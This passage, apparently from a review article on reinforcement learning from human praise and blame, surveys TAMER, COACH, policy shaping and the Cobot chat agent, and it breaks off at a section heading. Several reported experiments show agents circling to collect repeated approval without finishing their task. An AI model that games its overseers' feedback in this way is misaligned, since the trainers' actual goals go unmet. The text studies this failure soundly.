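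VI-TAMER, written for this experiment, keeps TAMER's model of the person's reactions but uses it to plan ahead. It recalculates the long-term value of every square about 40 times per step, so poor planning can't explain its failures.

Success became rarer as the discount factor rose. Agents with a discount factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than agents at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006), though not significantly more often than agents at 0.7. The groups had only 7 to 10 people each, but a check of the reaction models supports the explanation. In 35 of the 42 models, the frog could repeat at least one loop for a net gain in approval.

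Some trainers noticed that praise was not working, and one whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that it responded only to the punishment key. At a discount factor of 0, every trainer gave more praise than blame, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more blame. Agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than successful agents with the same discount factor.

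A trainer could avoid the loops by giving only punishment, which pushes the agent to finish quickly. This works only if every way of finishing is good. Knox and Stone later added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was, and an agent trained to end the punishment as soon as possible would head for the pit.

### Tasks that do not end

Another solution is to let the corridor robot keep earning approval after it reaches the door. If someone hands it a new parcel as soon as it arrives, and it starts again three steps away, it can earn a nod on every step forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 3.61 for shuttling back and forth.

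General positivity in the reactions also stops mattering when a task never ends, because adding the same positive amount to every reaction raises the value of all policies equally. In a task that ends, the addition favours whichever policy delays the end longest.

To test this, Knox and Stone ran the maze again with 125 new people and kept the data from 107. Reaching the water now sent the frog back to the start, and the algorithm treated this as another step in one continuous task. Performance no longer depended on the discount factor, except that agents with a factor of 1 did somewhat worse. With a factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained such a far-sighted agent from live human reward.

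The far-sighted agents had also learned more than a single route. The researchers put successful agents on ten squares away from the usual path, and 18 of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water from all ten. Then they blocked the path just before the water, which forced a detour. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 found a way round, as did 1 of 14 at 0.9 and 1 of 12 at 1, but none at 0 or 0.7. The agents at 0.99 may have visited more of the maze during training, which could account for part of their advantage on the unfamiliar squares.

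This success depends on the maze being small. VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of all 30 squares many times per step, but an agent in a realistic setting faces too many possible situations to do this and has to concentrate on those it could soon reach. When Knox and Stone gave the frog a planner of this kind, it took a median of 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Squares near the frog gained positive values first, while distant squares stayed at zero, so the frog kept to places it had already visited.

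When the task included the pit and attempts ended at the water or the pit, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER, probably because it was worse at finding the loops that accumulated reward. The researchers recommended short-sighted learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning as a research problem.

It would be hard to avoid these problems by copying the trainer's discount factor. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a person's discount factor cannot be observed, and that people do not usually discount the future at a constant rate. The paper was about learning from comparisons, and it found no rigorous treatment of the problem in that setting.

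### The observer has to do the looking ahead

A short-sighted agent can learn which actions the person likes, but not what the person wants them for. Knox and Stone say this forces the trainer to micromanage. Suppose the corridor door opens only with a key card on square 2. The person has to know this and nod at every step back towards the card. Someone who doesn't know will frown at steps the task requires, and a TAMER robot will stop taking them. A robot that pursues approval over time could still take them if the praise at the door outweighed the frowns.

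Short-sighted learning also moves the risk of error from the algorithm to the observer. An agent that pursues only the next reaction has no reason to set up a loop that keeps earning reward, but it also can't correct a person who misjudges the consequences. Some researchers consider this tradeoff worthwhile for powerful AI systems. *MONA* (2025), for example, combines a short-sighted agent with approval based on long-term effects, similar to the older proposal of an approval-directed agent.

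### Adding approval to a task reward

TAMER ignores any written reward, which wastes information when a good one exists. Mountain Car's reward of −1 per step is correct but gives little information about any single action. A trainer's reactions give more, though some are wrong. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the strengths of both. They took two finished models of trainers' reactions, one from an average trainer and one from the best of the 19, and tested eight ways of using them to help Sarsa(λ). They ran each test for 500 attempts and repeated it at least 30 times.

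Sarsa(λ) keeps an estimate of the long-term value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Predicted approval can enter at different points:

| How the learner uses predicted approval | Effect on total reward over 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the estimates only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best result with both trainers |
| Lets the TAMER agent choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
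| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Adds it permanently to the estimates | Better, if the estimates start low |
| Starts with it as the estimates | Small and inconsistent gain |
| Receives a bonus for reaching situations with higher predicted approval | Little effect |
| Has an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Better with the best trainer, much worse with the average one |
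| Receives it as an extra input | Worse than Sarsa(λ) alone |

In the three most reliable methods, the influence of approval shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so it halves about every 34 attempts and has almost disappeared by the end. Approval therefore guides the agent early on, and the written reward determines what it finally learns. Most of the successful combinations also ended up better than Sarsa(λ) did after twice as many attempts. These results come from one task, and the researchers report each method with the best of several settings, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

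The situation bonus failed even though it used the formula by Ng and colleagues, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and Stone used the highest predicted reaction in each situation as the formula's measure of how good that situation is. In the corridor, this number would be 1 on every square, because a step forward earns a nod everywhere, so the robot couldn't learn from the bonus that square 9 is better than square 2. Knox and Stone concluded that the reactions mostly carried information about which action is better in a given situation, and little about which situation is better to be in. This fits the idea that people were giving verdicts. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about which situations are better.

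### From hand-picked measurements to screen images

The early TAMER agents predicted a person's reaction from a weighted sum of measurements that researchers had chosen in advance, such as the column heights in Tetris. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts the reaction from the images on the screen. Before anyone trained the agent, the researchers taught part of the network to compress the images into 100 numbers. The software also stored every reaction and learned from it repeatedly, because people reacted only about once every 25 time steps.

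Nine people each spent 15 minutes using Deep TAMER to train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving around 1,000 reactions per session. The agents' average score passed that of their trainers after 7 minutes and that of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their own trainers, so people can judge some tasks better than they can perform them. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the same time. Bowling favoured Deep TAMER in this comparison, since the deep reinforcement learning algorithms do badly at it even after tens of millions of training steps.

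In a smaller comparison within this study, the gamma delay curve from the original TAMER work did worse than a flat curve that reached back 4 seconds. Trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, so their reactions came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that deserved the credit. The gamma curve gives only about 1% of the credit to anything that old. These trainers were judging the outcome, whereas TAMER assumes that trainers look ahead. The longer window linked the outcome to the action that caused it. This can work when the outcome follows within seconds, as in bowling, but not when consequences appear an hour later.

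### Recent work

GUIDE, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, moved back towards treating approval as ordinary reward. People rate the agent continuously on a scale from −1 to 1, and the software adds their ratings to a programmed reward that arrives only at the end of the task. When the person leaves, a model that predicts their ratings takes over. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) credit GUIDE with better results than earlier methods on difficult visual tasks. But in data from 50 people, who had rated agents for 5 to 10 minutes per task, they found that near-identical behaviour often received very different ratings at different times.

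Their explanation is that people's standards rise. Someone may praise an agent for exploring at first, then later mark it down for still not having found anything. Knox and Stone had expected this in 2008, and recommended models that give more weight to recent reactions. Ji and Chen instead compare only ratings given within 5 seconds of each other. Ten consecutive ratings make 45 pairs, and in each pair the behaviour with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the ratings are almost equal. The software then trains a reward model on these comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues did, but nobody has to compare clips.

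With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50, it fell slightly behind on the treasure-search task. A version that decided each comparison by a vote among all 50 people's reward models did best on every task, and on two it even beat a detailed reward written by experts. Ratings could be inconsistent because of inattention as well as rising standards. But performance dropped when the researchers removed the 5-second limit, which suggests that standards do shift.

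Comparisons also cancel out a person's general tendency to rate generously, but they do not by themselves prevent the corridor loop, because they do not set a zero point for reward. A reward model trained on them may still give mostly positive rewards, so an agent can gain by putting off the end of a task.

The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes this field's central theoretical contribution as the recognition that human feedback is not a reward in the standard sense. It classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as methods that replace the task reward with predicted human reactions. It classes COACH as a method that guides learning without replacing the reward, and COACH interprets a reaction as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour.

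## What people mean by praise and blame when they teach

TAMER treats a reaction as a judgment of one action. In experiments, human trainers praise agents that have not yet done anything right, and they may punish an action they praised earlier because the agent has since improved. These results contradict the simplest version of TAMER's idea, in which the same action in the same situation always deserves the same score.

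### Teaching a simulated cook

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. People dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, but could not give the robot orders. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do alone after the teaching. The robot learned by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.75.

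Trainers could also click on an object to show that a message was about it. The instructions described all messages as feedback, so a message about the spoon should have referred to something the robot had just done with the spoon. Many people instead clicked on the object they wanted the robot to use next. The clearest cases are rewards for the empty bowl or tray while it sat on the shelf, because a robot doing the task correctly would never earn them. Fifteen of the 18 people gave at least one such reward, and over half gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way.

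This is a problem for any method that treats a reaction as feedback on a past action. If the corridor robot has just stepped back and is hesitating, a person may nod to coax it forward. The software would then record the nod as approval for stepping back.

Most of the trainers also gave mainly positive messages in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that people were encouraging it as they would a pupil, and a few participants said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Another possible reason is that punishment had no visible effect. A Q-learning agent changes its choice only when it returns to the same situation, so a trainer could easily think it had ignored negative messages and stop sending them.

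Trainers sent an average of 0.77 feedback messages per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Many trainers said they gave more feedback once they concluded that it was helping. Many also stopped sending messages about single objects. The algorithm treated these exactly like general messages, and several people noticed that they "did not seem to be working". In both cases people formed a fairly accurate theory of how the robot learned and then changed how they taught.

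Thomaz and Breazeal then let trainers give guidance separately from rewards. A trainer could draw a yellow square around an object to influence the robot's next choice of action. Before acting, the robot also looked for one second at the object of each action it rated about equally good, so a long pause showed that it was uncertain and gave the trainer time to help. In another work called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues (2006) reported follow-up studies with 200 people. They found that guidance improved learning and that people taught better when the learner was more transparent. Learning was also more efficient and robust when the learner interpreted positive and negative feedback asymmetrically.

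### Praise for doing better than usual

Early praise makes more sense if people compare an action with what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning has a standard measure of this, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all the actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each action in that situation.

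Suppose an agent has three actions worth 10, 6 and 2. If it picks the worst one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.2. The middle action's advantage is its value minus this average, or 6 − 3.2 = +2.8. Once the agent has learned to pick the best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its average is 8.8 and the middle action's advantage is 6 − 8.8 = −2.8.

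| Action | Value | Advantage for an agent that mostly picks the worst action | Advantage for an agent that mostly picks the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | +6.8 | +1.2 |
| Middle | 6 | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Worst | 2 | −1.2 | −6.8 |

If a robot usually drops parcels in the corridor, a person might smile when it leaves one outside the wrong office. After a month of correct deliveries, the person would frown at the same mistake.

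MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, point out that professional animal trainers learn to reward large improvements more than small ones, to reward a half-right action only until the animal improves on it, and to give less praise as a behaviour becomes routine. For example, if the best action has a value of 10 and an agent always picks it, the agent's average is also 10, so the action has an advantage of 0 and earns no further praise.

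Feedback that fades over time could reflect tiredness, so MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people would change the sign of their feedback for the same action. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats).

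The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. On its third and last run, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On the first two runs, some participants had seen the dog walk straight through the green squares, others had seen the roundabout route, and others had seen it take the best route. The researchers compared reactions to the first step of the last run:

| The dog's first two runs | Mean reaction | Median reaction |
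|---|---|---|
| Worse than the last | +9.8 | +24 |
| The same as the last | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better than the last | −10.8 | −18 |

People thus tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. This is strong evidence against a fixed score, but fits the advantage formula less well. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of 0, yet these dogs received the most negative feedback on average, though the difference from the dogs that had got worse was not significant. Plausibly, people expected the dog to have learned something from two rounds of feedback and judged it against that expectation.

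### How COACH learns from relative praise

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding. Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, which amounts to a noisy estimate of its advantage. COACH has no critic and uses the person's reaction in its place:

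Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and f is the person's feedback. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the change. Dividing by π(s, a) gives more weight to rare actions, which would otherwise have too little influence because the agent seldom tries them.

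With the three actions above, suppose the poor learner tries the middle action and the person gives +2.8. The policy stores one preference number per action and converts these numbers into probabilities with softmax, so each probability is proportional to e raised to the action's number. With α at 0.05, the update raises the probability of the middle action from 10% to 12.2% and that of the best action from 10% to 10.6%, while the worst action falls from 80% to 77.1%. Later, when the agent mostly picks the best action, a reaction of −2.8 to the middle action lowers its probability from 10% to 8.1%. The agent can thus learn to choose the middle action more often at first and still move on to the best one.

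If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the slope of the agent's expected long-term reward and so lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The same holds if the feedback averages Q(s, a) minus any other number that does not depend on the action. That number cancels out on average because raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount.

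Nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers gave more praise than blame, whereas advantages always average zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action. Even so, if an agent learns by treating feedback as the advantage, a trainer who adds 3 points to every reaction in a situation makes the individual updates noisier but does not change their average direction.

Trainers usually can't see an agent's exact policy, so they estimate it from the agent's behaviour. They seem to be good at this. In one experiment in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 37 people trained a scripted dog over eight simulated days. Their ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

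### COACH in simulation and on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a small grid world. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping on forbidden squares, and a program supplied one of three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares, 0 elsewhere | Learns the task | Can fail | Poor at first, reasonable once feedback also reaches earlier actions |
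| The same, plus +1 for each correct step | Poor, because it avoids ending the attempt | Best | Almost as good as TAMER |
| The advantage of each action | Slow, and still poor after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | No improvement at all in 29% of runs | Best |

As expected, each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. The failures with other kinds are more informative, because a designer usually can't know in advance which kind a trainer will give. COACH performed best across the three kinds, although it needed a different setting for the first.

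The robot test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. The software assigned each press to the action taken six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier and gave decreasing credit to the actions before it. The credit halved about every half second for +1 and −1, but only about every four minutes for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence of actions.

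The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. In one, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave feedback of +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours, but not this one or another in which the robot went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. It failed to learn from the lure partly because, by design, it cannot assign credit to a long sequence of actions.

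TAMER also had trouble when trainers gave less praise over time. The researchers used it to teach a robot to stay still near the ball, by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this only once, it moved forward. If TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving, a single +1 can lower the prediction for staying to 3, so moving now has the higher prediction. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the rewarded action more likely.

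The robot results are more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the only trainer was a member of the research team who deliberately gave the relative, tapering feedback that COACH was designed to use.

### When COACH converges to the wrong policy

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied COACH with three kinds of feedback. They accept the original argument that COACH should converge to a good policy with advantage feedback. The other two kinds are one-step reward, in which the trainer reports only the immediate payoff of each action, and right-or-wrong feedback, in which an action earns 1 if it matches the behaviour the trainer has in mind and 0 otherwise. They conclude that COACH converges with both of these, but possibly to a poor policy.

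This is because COACH has no discount factor, so it treats a reward ten steps away as equal to an immediate one, even when the task makes later rewards worth less. In their example, going right pays 10 at once, while going left pays 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, going left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so going right is better. COACH effectively compares 14 with 10 and goes left, which is correct only when the task's discount factor is above 0.6.

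Their corrected version, E-COACH, keeps a running sum e of the directions for all the actions so far in an attempt:

e ← e + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × e

Here t is the number of steps since the attempt began, and the factor γᵗ gives later feedback less weight. Each reaction also adjusts the actions that led up to it. With one-step reward, this sum matches REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy towards higher discounted reward. With advantage feedback, the later reactions cancel out on average, because the expected advantage of an agent's own future choices is zero. Shah and colleagues prove convergence for all three kinds of feedback, although in principle the algorithm can stop at a saddle point, which is not a local optimum. In a 10-by-10 grid world, E-COACH did well with all three, while TAMER failed with one-step reward and had difficulty with advantage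 feedback.

The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that an agent following the trainer's intended behaviour receives a 1 at every step forever, so it doesn't cover tasks that end. In those tasks, the praise loop from the TAMER experiments returns, because E-COACH maximizes discounted feedback. With a discount factor of 0.9, a corridor robot three steps from the door would earn 2.71 by walking straight to it and about 5.26 by alternating forward and back, even though each backward step earns nothing. The same loop probably explains why Q-learning did well with right-or-wrong feedback in the analysis by Shah and colleagues, but badly with step-by-step praise in the 2017 simulation, where reaching the goal ended the attempt.

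### Praise as a message

When parents give a toddler a sweet for using the toilet, the child could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do because the parents rewarded it. Ho and colleagues call the first "reinforcement" and the second "communication", and they wanted to find out which one people have in mind when they teach.

Praise meant as an incentive and praise meant as a message often lead to the same behaviour. If the learner makes only one choice, or considers only its next reward, the action that earns the most praise is also the one the praise marks as correct. The behaviour can differ when the learner can repeat a praised step, because a learner that treats praise as reward may keep repeating the step to collect more. Someone who intends praise as an incentive should therefore make sure that this repetition earns no net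 reward, a precaution that isn't needed when praise is intended as a message.

People had to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The map had nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. Ho, Littman and colleagues reported the first experiment in 2015 in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. In it, 39 people each judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog. They could respond with anything from a shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

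Thirty-six of the 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. The researchers counted a loop that included punishment only if the person had said a dog would prefer that mix of treatment to nothing. The most striking loop led along the path, back through the garden and round to the start, and earned an average of +1.20 per lap.

Two styles of teaching were common. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues had not predicted this second style. They suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. A learner that interpreted each reward as "this step is correct" would misunderstand them.

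Another 80 people did the same task with different feedback labels. Half could give only physical treatment, from a shock to a biscuit, and half only verbal responses, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Loops with a net positive reward appeared in 36 of 40 cases with the physical labels and 35 of 40 with the verbal ones, so people apparently used even biscuits and shocks to communicate.

As a dog improves, a teacher might phase out the rewards for steps along the way, which would remove the loops. To test this, the researchers had people train a single dog that was scripted to improve over time. After two perfect days, the long loop still earned +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, it fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. But the dog still earned about 0.43 for each correct step along the way. An exact advantage signal would have fallen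 to zero by then, so this result doesn't fully fit COACH's model of people either.

### What happens when the learner maximizes praise

In the last set of experiments, people trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. There were three versions with 180 participants each. Two used virtual dogs, and the third used a virtual four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Training lasted ten simulated days of at most ten steps each.

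Two thirds of the participants, without knowing it, had a learner that maximized total reward. The rest had one that treated feedback as a clue to the behaviour the teacher wanted. This learner started with a list of possible target policies, up to 2,592 of them, and updated the probability of each one after every reaction:

P(target | feedback so far) ∝ P(target) × P(f₁ | target) × P(f₂ | target) × …

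Each factor is the chance that a teacher with that target in mind would have reacted as the person did. Praise for a step raises the probability of every policy that includes the step, and scolding lowers it.

Both kinds of learner came to stay on the path, but participants had much more success getting the message-reading learners to finish the task. The reward maximizers walked back and forth on the path to collect praise and did not reliably go into the house. Planning programs, which are better at finding loops that yield repeated praise, were generally harder to teach than programs that learned by trial and error.

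In simulations, a teacher that gave a large reward at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden could train every type of learner, including reward maximizers. The human teachers did not teach this way, even after their learner started going in circles. They rewarded reward maximizers no less than the other learners for steps along the path, and in one version they gave planning programs slightly more.

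This result is hard to reconcile with Knox and Stone's frog maze, where most people training the most far-sighted agents ended up giving more blame than praise. People may scold a misbehaving agent more without changing their general approach. The sessions in the path task were also short, so people had little time to work out what was going wrong.

The experiments also do not show how real children and dogs interpret praise. Ho and colleagues argue that children and dogs probably treat it as a message at least some of the time, since they are good at pursuing rewards and would otherwise constantly exploit their teachers. They also caution that people may mix the two approaches. A reward can signal "correct" partly because it is pleasant, and few teachers would use a shock to mean "well done".

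### Policy shaping

A simpler way to treat feedback as information is to keep a separate count for each action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), proposed an algorithm called Advise that treats each reaction as a label that marks an action as right or wrong, instead of converting it into a reward. If every label is correct with probability C, and the action has even odds of being right before any feedback arrives, Bayes' rule gives

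P(action is right) = Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

where D is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Suppose labels are correct 70% of the time, like the readings from some of the museum visitors' faces. One label in favour gives 70%, a lead of three gives 93%, and a lead of five gives 99%. The agent can multiply these probabilities by its own estimates from a task reward, so that feedback matters most where the agent has little experience of its own.

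A tenth nod makes the agent slightly more certain that a step is right but doesn't increase the reward for repeating it, so the nods create no incentive to go in circles. The formula also handles a reader that is usually wrong, as long as the designer knows this. If C is 0.3 and "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by three, the action has only a 7% chance of being right, though a majority vote would accept it.

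Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They report that it outperforms earlier methods in some scenarios and works well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference objected that counting labels essentially turns them back into values. This is true in the sense that D is a number attached to an action, but the agent doesn't add these numbers up over future steps, as it would with rewards.

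Policy shaping has trouble with relative praise. In an earlier version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues note that it assumes feedback does not depend on the agent's current behaviour. If a trainer praises the middle of the three actions five times while the agent is performing badly, then criticizes it five times once the agent is performing well, D returns to zero and the agent estimates a 50% chance that the action is right. Giving more weight to recent labels would help, but would discard some useful information.

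### Which interpretation fits which observer

An agent that treats praise as reward to accumulate is suited to trainers who plan their feedback as a set of incentives, for example by rewarding only completed deliveries. Few people plan feedback this way without being told to, and even experts make mistakes when they try.

A learner that treats feedback as evidence about the right action works better for a person who knows exactly what the robot should do and thinks of themselves as teaching it, such as an office manager showing a new robot the route to the post room. This approach works less well for complicated skills, where the trainer has to accept half-right attempts for a while. COACH is better suited to those skills, provided the same person watches long enough to know what the robot usually does. A visitor who sees the robot once doesn't know its usual behavior and may be comparing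 it with other robots, or with how a polite person would behave.

None of these interpretations fits someone who is not trying to teach. A person who winces when the robot drops a parcel is reacting to what the event means for them, with no target policy in mind and no intent to send a message. In the taxi experiment, Cui and colleagues could not read an action's advantage from faces, which suggests that COACH would work poorly with such reactions. They had more success estimating the value of each object and letting the taxi choose its actions accordingly. For reactions of this kind, it does make sense for the agent to plan ahead, since picking up a second passenger is as good as picking up the first.

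If a trainer has gradually stopped praising a correct step, silence means that the robot should carry on, and COACH handles this well because zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged. Silence from a passer-by may mean nothing. An office robot will meet both trainers and passers-by, and the same person can switch roles during a morning. A button for deliberate feedback would let the software tell the two roles apart. If it could only read faces, it would have to guess, and a wrong guess could make the robot treat a passer-by's bad mood as feedback on how it delivers parcels.

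## Whose approval counts

TAMER and COACH agents usually learn from one trainer at a time, but Cobot learned from many. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe connecting the program to LambdaMOO, an online world where people typed to each other in shared rooms. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty users. From May to October 2000 it took 63,123 unprompted actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished it. The researchers counted 3,171 reward and punishment events, so at most about one action in twenty drew a reward or punishment.

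Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions. Four started a conversation on some topic, for instance by quoting a sentence from the sports pages of the *Boston Globe*. Two started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Cobot could also comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or stay silent.

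Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Commands that people already used on each other, such as "hug" and "spank", also counted, but with a smaller weight. Cobot credited each reaction to its latest unprompted action and, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, partly to earlier ones. Some users probably added noise by rewarding or punishing it for its answers to questions, which were not part of the learning.

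Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues did this partly because tastes differ, and partly because people would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. They also expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want them to dominate Cobot's behavior. Participation was indeed uneven. One person, User M, accounted for 594 of the training events, or nearly 19%, while 218 of the 254 users gave 20 or fewer.

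For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing actions almost at random. For User M, it learned to start a roll call 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted towards roll calls when User M came in and back when User M left. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, which Cobot learned to choose 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A few users' preferences depended on circumstances. User O, for example, particularly disliked roll calls when there had already been several.

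The average reward fell over the five months, but punishments also became rarer, and even Users M and S reacted less often once Cobot had learned what they liked. So the lower average may not mean that the learning failed, although it normally would. Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied users stop reacting, and also that users get bored, since people in LambdaMOO prized novelty. A designer cannot tell from the falling average alone whether users are satisfied or bored.

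### Giving each person an equal say

For the way Cobot combined policies, the researchers refer to a method by Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton's starting point is that rewards from different people are not comparable. Someone who habitually gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's should not get twice the control. The method therefore gives each person present the same total amount of influence:

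π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

Here π(x, a) is the probability of action a in situation x, and both sums run over the people present. Person s casts votes vₛ(x, a), which add up to 1 across the actions. The weight αₛ(x) is the share of their influence they give to situation x, and these shares add up to 1 across all situations. People can therefore concentrate their influence on the situations that matter most to them, but they can't increase their total influence by giving stronger feedback.

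Suppose one user wants only roll calls and another wants half roll calls and half silence. If both vote for exactly what they want with equal weight, Cobot starts a roll call 75% of the time. The second user could get an even mixture by voting for silence alone. Shelton's algorithm adjusts everyone's votes in this way until nobody could gain by changing theirs (a Nash equilibrium). It stores each person's preferences separately from their votes. If it stored only the votes, Cobot would fall completely silent when the first user left the room, which the second user never wanted.

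Adding up different people's rewards can produce bad results. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent can go round either of two loops, each pleasing a different person. An agent that maximizes the sum picks one loop and stays on it, so the other person gets no reward. Shelton's algorithm instead chooses a direction at random each time the agent reaches the fork.

### From approval to good conduct

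Cobot only had to be good company. To conclude that an agent trained on people's approval would also behave well, one needs three premises:

1. People's reactions reflect their values.
2. Those values are worth following.
3. Combining the reactions preserves the values.

People's reactions to an action reflect their values, but also their mood and how familiar the action is, so the reactions can change while the action's merits stay the same. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a paper on how people learn and enforce norms, argues that much enforcement comes from a simple process in which familiar behaviour makes people feel good and therefore friendlier, while unfamiliar behaviour makes them uneasy and less friendly. It cites experiments in which people punished less after an unrelated video had made them happy than after one had made them angry. People might therefore frown when a robot does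 something useful, just because the action is unusual. In LambdaMOO, familiarity seems to have had the opposite effect, as features that had been popular came to irritate people.

Averaging feedback from many people should remove most of the effect of individual moods, but not of shared habits. Societies have informal rules about how to punish, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls metanorms, and these rules vary substantially. Two groups may disapprove equally of a robot that blocks a doorway, but if only one considers scolding polite, the robot will receive very different signals from them.

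The premise that people's values are worth following fails most clearly when a majority approves of cruelty. Suppose nine people in an office enjoy humiliating a trainee. When a robot dumps the trainee's parcels on the floor, nine people laugh and one winces. The laughs are sincere, and collecting more of them would only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong answer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, acknowledge that history includes many social orders, such as slavery, whose practices people considered appropriate at the time.

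This can happen without anyone being malicious. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and colleagues, which found that women volunteered for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, were asked to do them more often, and agreed more often. A scheduling program that learned from how willingly people agreed to take minutes would probably learn to ask women.

### Observers who count too much or not at all

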